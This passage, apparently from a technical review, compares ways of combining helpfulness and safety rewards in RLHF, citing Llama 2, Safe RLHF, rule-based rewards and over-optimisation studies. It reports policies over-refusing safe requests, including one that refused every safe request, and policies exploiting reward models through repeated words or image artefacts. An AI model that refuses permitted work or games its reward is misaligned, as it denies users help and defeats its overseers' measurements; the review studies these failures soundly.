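| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | **1.05** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.15 | **0.75** | 1.4 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | **0.25** | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.10 | **−2.2** |

The sum picks A, the gate picks B, and the product picks C. Only D meets the constraint.

The weighted sum is highest for A when w is below about 1.06 and for D when w is above that. No weight makes the sum highest for B or C, the compromises, because both lie below the straight line from A to D on a plot of h against s.

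The product favours balance, since a low value of either score pulls the result down. It ranks responses the same way as log h + log s, an equally weighted sum on a logarithmic scale. It only works with scores that can't be negative, because two scores of −2 would multiply to 4.

When the safety score is above the threshold, the gate uses only the helpfulness score, so B's 80 per cent chance of being unsafe does not lower its reward. Below the threshold, the gate uses only the safety score. A and D therefore get the same reward of 0.10, which is A's safety score and D's helpfulness score.

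A constraint on the average cost is much looser than one on every response, because very safe refusals can offset unsafe answers. A policy that gives A half the time and D the other half has an average cost of 0 and an average helpfulness of 0.525, and no other mix that meets the constraint has a higher average helpfulness.

### Llama 2's gate

Meta's gate also takes account of the prompt. With R_s as the safety model's score and R_h as the helpfulness model's, both between 0 and 1, *Llama 2* gives the combined score as

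$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On a tagged prompt, the policy gets no reward for helpfulness. Tagging the prompt in the example would change the gate's choice from B to D.

The tags are important because the threshold alone misses many unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, the threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses but override the helpfulness score for more safe ones.

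The reward jumps at the threshold. If B's probability of being safe fell from 0.16 to 0.14, its reward would drop from 0.75 to 0.14. PPO can still use this reward because it doesn't need a smooth one, but a small error by the safety model near the threshold can change the reward a lot.

Before training the policy, Meta converted the combined score back to an unbounded one with the logit function, log(R_c/(1 − R_c)), and then whitened it, which normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Meta found this important for stable training and for keeping the reward in proportion to the KL penalty. But Meta did not compare the gate with a sum or a product, so Llama 2's results provide little evidence about which rule is best. Meta trained its safety model mainly on preferences, but an unmodified classifier could take its place in the formula.

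### Safe RLHF's adjustable weight

*Safe RLHF* starts from a constraint on every response, which is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, and replaces it with a constraint on the average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0,$$

where R is the reward model's score, C the cost model's score and d a safety margin. The Lagrangian method turns this into

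$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; -\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] + d).$$

At any moment, the policy trains on a weighted sum, (R − λC)/(1 + λ), along with a KL penalty. The researchers update the multiplier λ as training goes on:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k (\mathbb{E}[C] + d).$$

The multiplier λ rises while the policy breaks the constraint and falls once the policy meets it. In the second and third rounds of training, d was 3, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower, and −3 corresponds to about a 5 per cent probability of harm. α was 0.04 in these rounds. If λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, the policy exceeds the limit by 2 and λ rises to 1.08. If the average cost is −4 instead, λ falls to 0.96 and helpfulness counts for slightly more.

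Over three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent, and human evaluators also found the final policy more helpful than the original. The later rounds also added new training data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

A narrower test compared the multiplier with fixed weights by training policies on R − νC for seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the multiplier, according to GPT-4's judgements of the answers. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value has the same optimum. The advantage must therefore come from changing the weight during training, or from reaching a value that wasn't among the seven tested.

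Annotators also agreed with one another more often when asked about helpfulness and harm separately. They agreed on 69.0 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 66.5 per cent of safety judgements, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. This supports training a separate model on each question, whether or not either model is a classifier.

Whether a plain classifier can supply the cost remains disputed, since *Safe RLHF* and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reached opposite conclusions.

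### Sparrow's rule model

Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind presented in 2022, used a separate model to detect broken rules. DeepMind wrote 23 rules for good dialogue and asked human raters about each rule separately, as well as asking which answer was better. The rule model takes a rule as part of its input and predicts whether a response violates it, so one network covers all the rules.

People who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule succeeded 8 per cent of the time. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that DeepMind's original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. The difference reflects everything DeepMind changed in Sparrow's training, so it doesn't show how much the rule model contributed.

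This approach needs a lot of human labelling. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report that Sparrow's data contained more than 14,000 annotated conversations. They also note that Sparrow's developers did not fit the combination of scores so that the total reward would rank responses correctly. The method that Mu, Helyar and colleagues developed at OpenAI addresses both problems.

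### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues broke a safety policy into yes-or-no statements called propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's values". A language model prompted with a description of the policy grades each proposition, and its probabilities for the words "yes" and "no" give the probability that the proposition is true. They chose a grader trained only to be helpful because it identified disallowed content more precisely. They never trained it on the safety policy, and needed only 518 labelled responses to refine its prompts.

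The total reward is a sum:

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i,$$

where R_rm is the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons and the φ_i are the graded probabilities. The desired behaviour depends on the request. A request for criminal advice calls for a brief refusal, a message about self-harm for a sympathetic one, and a harmless request for a full answer, so each kind has its own propositions and weights.

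Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on about 6,700 prompts, each with four synthetic responses whose correct order followed from the rules. For each pair, the loss was

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big).$$

Suppose the helpfulness model scores a harmful answer 2 and a good refusal 1, which gives a loss of 2. If the rules add 1 to the refusal and subtract 1 from the harmful answer, the refusal scores 1 point higher and the loss is 0. The fitting changes neither the reward model nor the grader. It takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each kind of request are enough.

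The researchers compared three policies of a size similar to GPT-4. One was trained on helpfulness data alone, another also used human safety comparisons, and the third used the rules. This table gives the results, in per cent, of a blind human evaluation. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Safety signal | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined |
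|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human comparisons | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The rules clearly beat the human comparisons on the combined score, but their lead over the helpfulness-only policy is close to the margin of error. The test was easy for all three policies, with 283 requests that they should answer and only 70 that they should refuse. The differences were clearer on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 85.7 per cent of the helpfulness-only policy's responses safe, compared with 95.2 per cent with the rules and 98.8 per cent with human comparisons. A developer who mostly wants to avoid harm might therefore choose the human data and accept the extra refusals.

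The policies also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning. In tests on a smaller policy, using the synthetic examples without the rule-based reward improved safety only moderately. Using the reward without the examples produced a safe policy, though it refused more often. The reward therefore seems to account for most of the gain in safety.

Keeping rules out of a reward model's training data can help, as an early failure at OpenAI shows. The first reward model OpenAI trained with human safety comparisons produced a policy that refused every safe request in the evaluation. Safety data made up only 1 per cent of the comparisons, but it caused this failure because it had too few examples of a refusal losing to a proper answer. Mu and colleagues had to add refusals as low-ranked answers and retrain the model. A separate rule can penalise such refusals directly, and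 adding the rules to the corrected reward model cut refusals of safe requests by a further 16 percentage points on the smaller policy.

### What separate models cost

Two networks take more memory than one network with two heads. *Safe RLHF*'s reward and cost models each had 7 billion parameters, as many as the policy. At 16 bits per parameter, each needs about 14 gigabytes for its weights alone. The extra time matters less, because scoring a response takes a single pass through the network while generating it takes one pass per token. The extra memory and time affect users only if the developer also uses the models to select responses after training.

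Rule-based rewards take more compute because the grader has to judge 13 to 18 propositions for each response. A smaller grader would use less compute but be much less accurate. Average accuracy on the labelled responses was 93.6 per cent for the largest grader, 74.8 per cent for one built with about 0.5 per cent of the compute, and 43.8 per cent for the smallest. Policies trained with smaller graders stayed about as safe but refused more safe requests. A classifier trained on labels may lose less accuracy at small sizes than a language model that relies on a prompt.

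Differences in scale are easier to fix. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 4 and safety scores one of 0.5, an equally weighted sum mostly reflects helpfulness. Dividing each score by its standard deviation corrects this, but can magnify trivial differences in safety once nearly every response is safe. Fitting the weights to known rankings, as OpenAI did, avoids this. Multiplying the scores together requires no rescaling, since doubling either score doubles every reward and leaves the order unchanged. With a Lagrange multiplier, doubling the costs and the margin halves the required value of λ, though λ may take some time to reach it.

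The most serious drawback is that an unchanged classifier may not suit the text it scores. It was trained on a fixed set of examples, while the policy keeps changing and may start producing unsafe responses that the classifier marks as safe. The classifier's rules may also differ from the developer's. Llama Guard 3, for example, produced the least safe policies in Jiang and colleagues' comparison.

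The usual remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's own responses. Meta collected new comparisons every week from its latest policies, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses unlike its training data. It also checked its reward models against a more general one trained on public datasets, and saw no sign that the scores had diverged. *Safe RLHF* also used fresh responses in each round.

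Retraining changes the classifier, but continuing to train it on class labels for its original task should cause less forgetting than switching to comparisons. A developer can also retrain it on the old and new labels together. A developer using a prompted grader only needs to edit the prompt, and the change applies immediately to every response.

Separate models also can't learn from each other's data through shared weights. Meta's results suggest that this loss is real but easy to reduce by mixing the data. Meta trained its safety model on a mix containing 10 per cent helpfulness data, which particularly improved accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe. The helpfulness model, whose training included some safety data, predicted 62.8 per cent of Meta's safety comparisons correctly, close to the safety model's 64.5. The gap was wider on helpfulness comparisons, where the helpfulness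 model scored 63.2 per cent and the safety model 56.2.

A developer can also give the classifier's score to the preference model as an input, without sharing any weights, as Oprea and Bâra did with a toxicity score. This leaves the classifier intact, but the preference model depends on its scores, so replacing the classifier would mean retraining the preference model too.

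## What each design does to the policy trained on it

A reward model with higher preference accuracy may not train a better policy, though developers usually choose between reward models on that assumption. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, so a gap of 0.001 counts as much as a gap of 10. The test pairs may also look nothing like the responses the policy writes. And developers measure accuracy before training, when the policy hasn't yet learned to write responses that score highly for bad reasons.

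### Probabilities and log odds as rewards

The size of the gap between two rewards matters. Suppose a safety classifier, used directly as a reward, gives two responses to the same prompt probabilities s of 0.999 and 0.998 of being safe. These rewards differ by 0.001. Converting them to log odds, log(s/(1 − s)), gives 6.91 and 6.21, which differ by 0.69 because the second response is twice as likely to be unsafe.

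The conversion doesn't change preference accuracy, but it does affect the policy. With a KL penalty of strength β, if one response's reward is Δ higher than another's, the optimal policy's odds of writing the first rather than the second are e^{Δ/β} times the starting policy's odds. The table shows the effect at β = 0.1 for a policy that can write only two responses and starts out equally likely to write either.

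| Reward | Gap | Change in odds | Final probabilities, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.001 | × 1.01 | 50.2 and 49.8 |
| Log odds | 0.69 | × 1,034 | 99.9 and 0.1 |

When the reward is the classifier's probability, the KL penalty almost cancels the classifier's signal. Using log odds instead makes the policy almost stop writing a response that the classifier rates 99.8 per cent likely to be safe. That makes sense only if the classifier can distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000, which would take very good calibration.

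Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples several responses to each prompt and normalises their rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the group contains only these two responses, their rewards become +1 and −1 whether they started as probabilities or log odds. Even a meaningless gap of 0.001 then gives the policy as strong a signal as a large gap would.

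Adding a third response that is 50 per cent likely to be safe brings the difference back:

| Probability of being safe | Normalised probability | Normalised log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0.998 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | −1.41 | −1.41 |

Both versions now penalise the risky response about equally, but only the log-odds version still gives the two safe responses substantially different scores. Under group normalisation, the weight of a small gap depends on which other responses were sampled from the policy.

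### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that small gaps between scores can slow training no matter how accurate the scores are. They measured these gaps with reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such responses. In the two-response example, the variance is 0.00000025 with probabilities as rewards and 0.12 with log odds.

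Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts when training starts. Razin and colleagues' main theorem says that the time T needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount satisfies

$$T \ge C\,V^{-1/3},$$

where C depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the policy network. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true quality of the responses as well as to the reward model's own score. When the variance is small, so is the gradient that updates the policy, and the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't quickly grow.

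The theorem covers any policy that generates text token by token with the usual softmax output. It assumes bounded rewards, infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. It also assumes the rewards aren't rescaled, so it doesn't directly describe a method that divides them by each group's standard deviation.

Two further theorems use a simpler policy, with a separate adjustable number for every possible response. A perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve this policy if it gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. A reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve it quickly if it scores one good response far above all the others, because the policy soon learns to write that response. The last theorem shows that which of two reward models works better can depend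 on the starting policy.

A safety filter could easily run into this problem. If a policy already answers nearly every prompt safely, the filter gives almost all its responses a probability near 1, so the variance is tiny. The same filter would provide a strong signal to a policy whose answers are safe half the time.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated the scores of ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 rated attributes, as true quality. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose responses came from the policy itself rather than from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they measured:

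| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses, per cent | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

Each reward model was used to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO, a method related to PPO that takes less compute. ArmoRM defined true quality in this experiment. The compressed reward model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the trained reward models even raised it more than ArmoRM itself did.

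After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These coefficients come from only six reward models, and the negative ones are due in large part to the compressed model, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. Among the five ordinary models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made those models better.

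Accuracy on a standard test set can be misleading. The ordinary model trained without any policy responses was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on the text it would have to score. Reward models of this kind trained the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

High reward variance helps mainly early in training. In longer runs with the trained reward models, true quality levelled off sooner than with ArmoRM and sometimes fell. More accurate reward models also usually reached a given quality with less divergence from the starting policy. Useful variance is also hard to add. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance but also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradients, and scaling the rewards didn't change the pattern in preliminary experiments.

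In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model varied from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest reward variance for every policy, and the scores it gave rose the most. But it was inaccurate, so true quality did not improve to match.

### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train the best policies. They trained T5 language models of three sizes to write long answers to factual questions, using PPO and separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at many points in its training, which gave accuracies of 49 to 69 per cent for relevance, 64 to 77 for factuality and 44 to 70 for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a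 reward model with accuracy below the top of its range.

Accuracy here means binary classification accuracy, so the experiment is relevant to classifiers used as rewards. But other reward models, not people, judged the policies. These judges were 69.6, 77.8 and 70.9 per cent accurate, less than a point better than the most accurate reward models under test, so their judgments are weak evidence that those models trained worse policies.

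Chance could also produce much of the pattern. If twenty reward models trained equally good policies and the measurements were noisy, the best policy would appear to come from a reward model other than the most accurate one nineteen times in twenty.

Reward variance only partly explains the results. Compared with the most accurate reward models, those that trained the best policies gave rewards that varied more for relevance and completeness but less for factuality. These figures describe variation over the course of training, not across responses to a single prompt, so they don't test the theorem directly. Chen and colleagues suggest that policies overfit to very accurate reward models. That is possible, but the experiment is better evidence that small differences in accuracy don't always matter than that higher accuracy makes policies worse.

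### What RewardBench 2 predicts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between accuracy and policy quality with far more reward models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. On most of it, the reward model has to score the one good response above three bad ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. One of the six sections asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and also checks whether the score gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gaps among the right ones.

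The benchmark predicted reward models' performance in best-of-n sampling well. The researchers generated 16 answers to each question in seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and had 113 reward models each pick the best answer. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. This close link is unsurprising, since best-of-n sampling uses only how the reward model ranks the answers.

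With PPO, however, higher reward model accuracy made little difference above a fairly low threshold. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on example answers. Its average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before PPO. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that scored about the same, close to the 60.3 that the same model reached with DPO on the same preference data.

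Some of the most accurate reward models trained poor policies. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version, instead of on Tulu. Although both descend from the same base model, the mismatch significantly lowered the policy's results, and changing the KL penalty didn't remove the effect. Reward models whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO also did worse. The same reward models still worked well for best-of-n sampling, so a developer who tested them only that way would have missed the problem.

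This affects anyone who starts a reward model from an off-the-shelf classifier, because the classifier and the policy will often have been trained from different starting models. Malik and colleagues didn't test classifiers, but their results suggest that this mismatch could harm the policy during PPO more than any gain in preference accuracy would help it. A developer could avoid the mismatch by training the classifier from the policy's starting model, if the class labels are still available.

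Malik and colleagues also question the usual advice to train a reward model for only one pass through the comparisons. Eight of their eighteen best models were trained for two passes, and several of these produced good policies.

The correlation of 0.87 may not carry over to preferences that vary from person to person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by their scores on three benchmarks of individual preference, then compared those rankings with the results the models produced. The best benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. The other two had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Malik and colleagues mostly tested tasks with right and wrong answers, which give a reward model a clearer standard to learn.

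### A cost model against 14 classifiers

In the most direct comparison found so far, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained Alpaca-7B with a cost model and, separately, with plain classifiers. Both setups used a separate reward model to score helpfulness, and PPO with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier. The classifier runs used 14 binary classifiers, one for each category of harm, and took either their highest or their average probability as the cost. The paper also trained a policy with a single reward model that learned from overall preferences.

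GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of the original Alpaca-7B. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Safety signal | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model | 85.6 | 82.6 |
| 14 classifiers, highest probability | 74.0 | 64.5 |
| 14 classifiers, average probability | 69.4 | 59.1 |
| Single model of overall preference | 65.1 | 68.6 |

The cost model did best by a wide margin on both measures. The policies trained on the classifiers were more helpful than the one trained on overall preferences, but less harmless.

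Averaging did worse than taking the maximum, probably because the number of categories a response falls into is a poor measure of how harmful it is. Suppose one response has a 98 per cent probability of encouraging violence and 1 per cent in each of the other 13 categories, while another has 20 per cent in all 14. Averaging penalises the second response more (20 per cent against 8), whereas taking the maximum penalises the first more (98 per cent against 20).

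Ji and colleagues conclude that a cost model trained on rankings beats one based on classifiers. But they trained their cost model on safety labels as well as rankings, with the same kind of loss as in *Safe RLHF*. The experiment therefore compares labels plus rankings with labels alone, so it is evidence for joint training rather than for ranking on its own.

The two kinds of cost also differ in scale. The cost model gives safe responses negative values, whereas a probability is never negative. If the Lagrangian method requires the average cost to be at or below zero, probabilities can never meet that limit, and the multiplier keeps rising however safe the policy becomes. Probabilities near 0 or 1 also produce the small gaps between scores described earlier. Training on log odds with a suitable limit would have tested the classifiers more fairly.

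The cost model's advantage probably didn't come from cleaner data. In the larger release of the dataset, annotators agreed on 82 per cent of safety labels but 61 per cent of harmlessness comparisons. Even noisy comparisons can distinguish between two harmful answers that would get the same binary label.

The result agrees with *Safe RLHF*, but the same research group produced both. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* found the opposite with a classifier trained on better-matched data.

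### Plain and preference-tuned CLIP

In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with three reward models built from the same kind of network. One was plain CLIP, a classifier. The other two, PickScore and HPSv2.1 (a later version of Human Preference Score v2), are preference models made by fine-tuning CLIP on people's choices between images.

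Training with plain CLIP, PickScore or HPSv2.1 as the reward model made images more realistic and detailed. The improvement with plain CLIP was limited, which Shen and colleagues attribute to its lack of training on human preferences. PickScore and HPSv2.1 gave images of similar quality, but training with PickScore was faster and more stable. The comparison uses sample images, not measurements, so it doesn't show how large the differences were.

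The training method, SRPO, may have helped plain CLIP. It scores each image twice, once with a wanted quality such as realism added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and uses the difference as the reward. Telling a realistic picture from an unrealistic one is a classification task that CLIP can do without preference training. Plain CLIP might have fallen further behind with an ordinary reward, which measures only how well the image matches the prompt.

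Retained classification ability should also matter directly in SRPO, because the method works only if the reward model recognises the added words. "Painting", which is very common in HPSv2.1's training data, gave the best results, while "Cyberpunk", which is rare, gave images with grid-like flaws. A reward model that had lost much of CLIP's classification ability would presumably respond to fewer words. This is a guess, because Shen and colleagues didn't measure how much of that ability PickScore or HPSv2.1 had kept.

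### Scoring images in pairs or one at a time

A reward model can compare two responses directly instead of scoring each separately. In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one that takes two images together and predicts which is better, based on how realistic the vehicles look. Their policy generates videos of unusual driving scenes, such as a car spinning on the spot.

The researchers compared this pairwise model with a pointwise one, which gives each image its own score. Both used the same frozen vision network, with different layers on top. The pairwise model predicted 95 per cent of the test preferences correctly and the pointwise model 91 per cent. To create these preferences, the researchers made worse images by giving the video generator less guidance and adding distortions, then labelled the less degraded version of each vehicle as better, without asking people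 to judge.

Unlike ordinary reward models, the pointwise model could only give scores between 0 and 1. Its Bradley-Terry loss used the difference between two scores, which could be at most 1, so the model could never give a preference a probability above 0.73, and its loss on a pair could never fall below 0.31. Training therefore kept pushing the scores apart on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Unbounded scores might have closed some of the four-point gap.

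To turn comparisons into rewards, the researchers generated 16 videos of each scene and compared every vehicle across all of them. A video's reward was the share of comparisons it won with a probability above 0.85, with larger vehicles counting for more. A video that wins all its comparisons above this threshold gets a reward of 1 even if the others are nearly as good, and comparisons in which neither video passes the threshold earn nothing. The threshold avoids the problem of group normalisation turning a meaningless gap into a strong signal.

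After 200 training steps on five kinds of scene, policies trained with the pairwise reward produced vehicles with better shapes, textures and lighting. The pointwise reward brought limited improvement and sometimes produced artefacts, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting the reward model. They show example images but report no scores or human ratings for this comparison. Because accuracy, the range of the scores and the method of computing rewards changed together, the better policies can't be credited to the extra four points of accuracy.

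### Over-optimisation

A reward model with high accuracy and healthy variance can still fail once the policy has moved far enough from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens by using a "gold" reward model as the standard of quality, as Yang and colleagues later did to test GRM. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

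$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training set. A larger a makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger b brings the decline sooner.

Quality peaks at d = e^{a/b − 1} and returns to its starting level at e times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak comes at a divergence of about 20, with a gain of 1.8. With b = 0.3, it comes at about 106, with a gain of 3.1. A modest reduction in b therefore lets the policy train much further before quality falls, but preference accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't measure b.

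Larger policies gained less from the reward model but over-optimised by about the same amount, and their gold scores peaked at a similar divergence. In the same set-up, a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved, but at a given divergence it raised the reward model's own score without measurably improving the gold score. In the tests of GRM and of joint training on ratings, a penalty might likewise have stopped the weaker policies before they declined, without making them any better at the divergence they had reached.

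Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to policies trained by methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law also includes the amount of preference data used to train the reward model, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results.

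These studies used models as judges, but the same failure appears in image experiments judged by people. Shen and colleagues trained FLUX with five methods, all using HPSv2.1 as the reward model, and asked people to rate the images. The last two columns give the percentage of images rated excellent.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 score | Realism | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
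| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 29.4 |

The four methods that raised the HPSv2.1 score all lowered the overall rating. SRPO left the score unchanged and raised the rating more than fivefold. HPSv2 is known to favour reddish images. Shen and colleagues subtract one of an image's scores from the other, which largely cancels such a bias because the bias raises both scores. The reward model was the same in every row, so how developers use a reward model can matter more than how they built it.

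### Whether retained classification ability helps

None of these studies measured classification before and after preference training, so it is still unknown whether retaining classification ability slows over-optimisation. A reward model that still recognises unsafe or irrelevant responses might be harder to exploit with them. GRM's resistance to over-optimisation offers some support for this, but GRM preserved text generation, not classification. Huo and colleagues tested something closer to this idea when they skipped responses whose features lay far from labelled examples and got a better policy.

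However, retained classification ability can protect the policy only if it affects the reward. In the earlier linear model, preference training leaves the classifier intact when the two heads are orthogonal, as with c = (1, −1) for the class score and p = (1, 1) for the reward. If the policy moves from a response with features (2, 1) to one with features (2, 4), the class score falls from 1 to −2, correctly changing the classification from safe to unsafe. But the reward still doubles from 3 to 6, because it does not include the class score.

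Policies can also exploit a classifier used directly as the reward. The review classifier that Ziegler and colleagues used had lost no classification ability to preference training, yet without a KL penalty the policy learned to write strings of repeated words. In the driving study, both reward models kept their vision network frozen, so training could not have degraded it, but the pointwise model still led to artefacts. Policies exploit a reward model's errors on the text or images they produce, and a safety classifier isn't trained to penalise padding or flattery.

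A retained classification head may be more useful as a warning. Running it on the policy's responses takes almost no extra compute, because the reward model has already computed the features. If the reward rises while the class scores fall, that would be a reason to stop training. The head would miss errors that come from the shared features, because those would affect both heads. A separate, frozen copy of the original classifier is less exposed to such errors but requires a second network.
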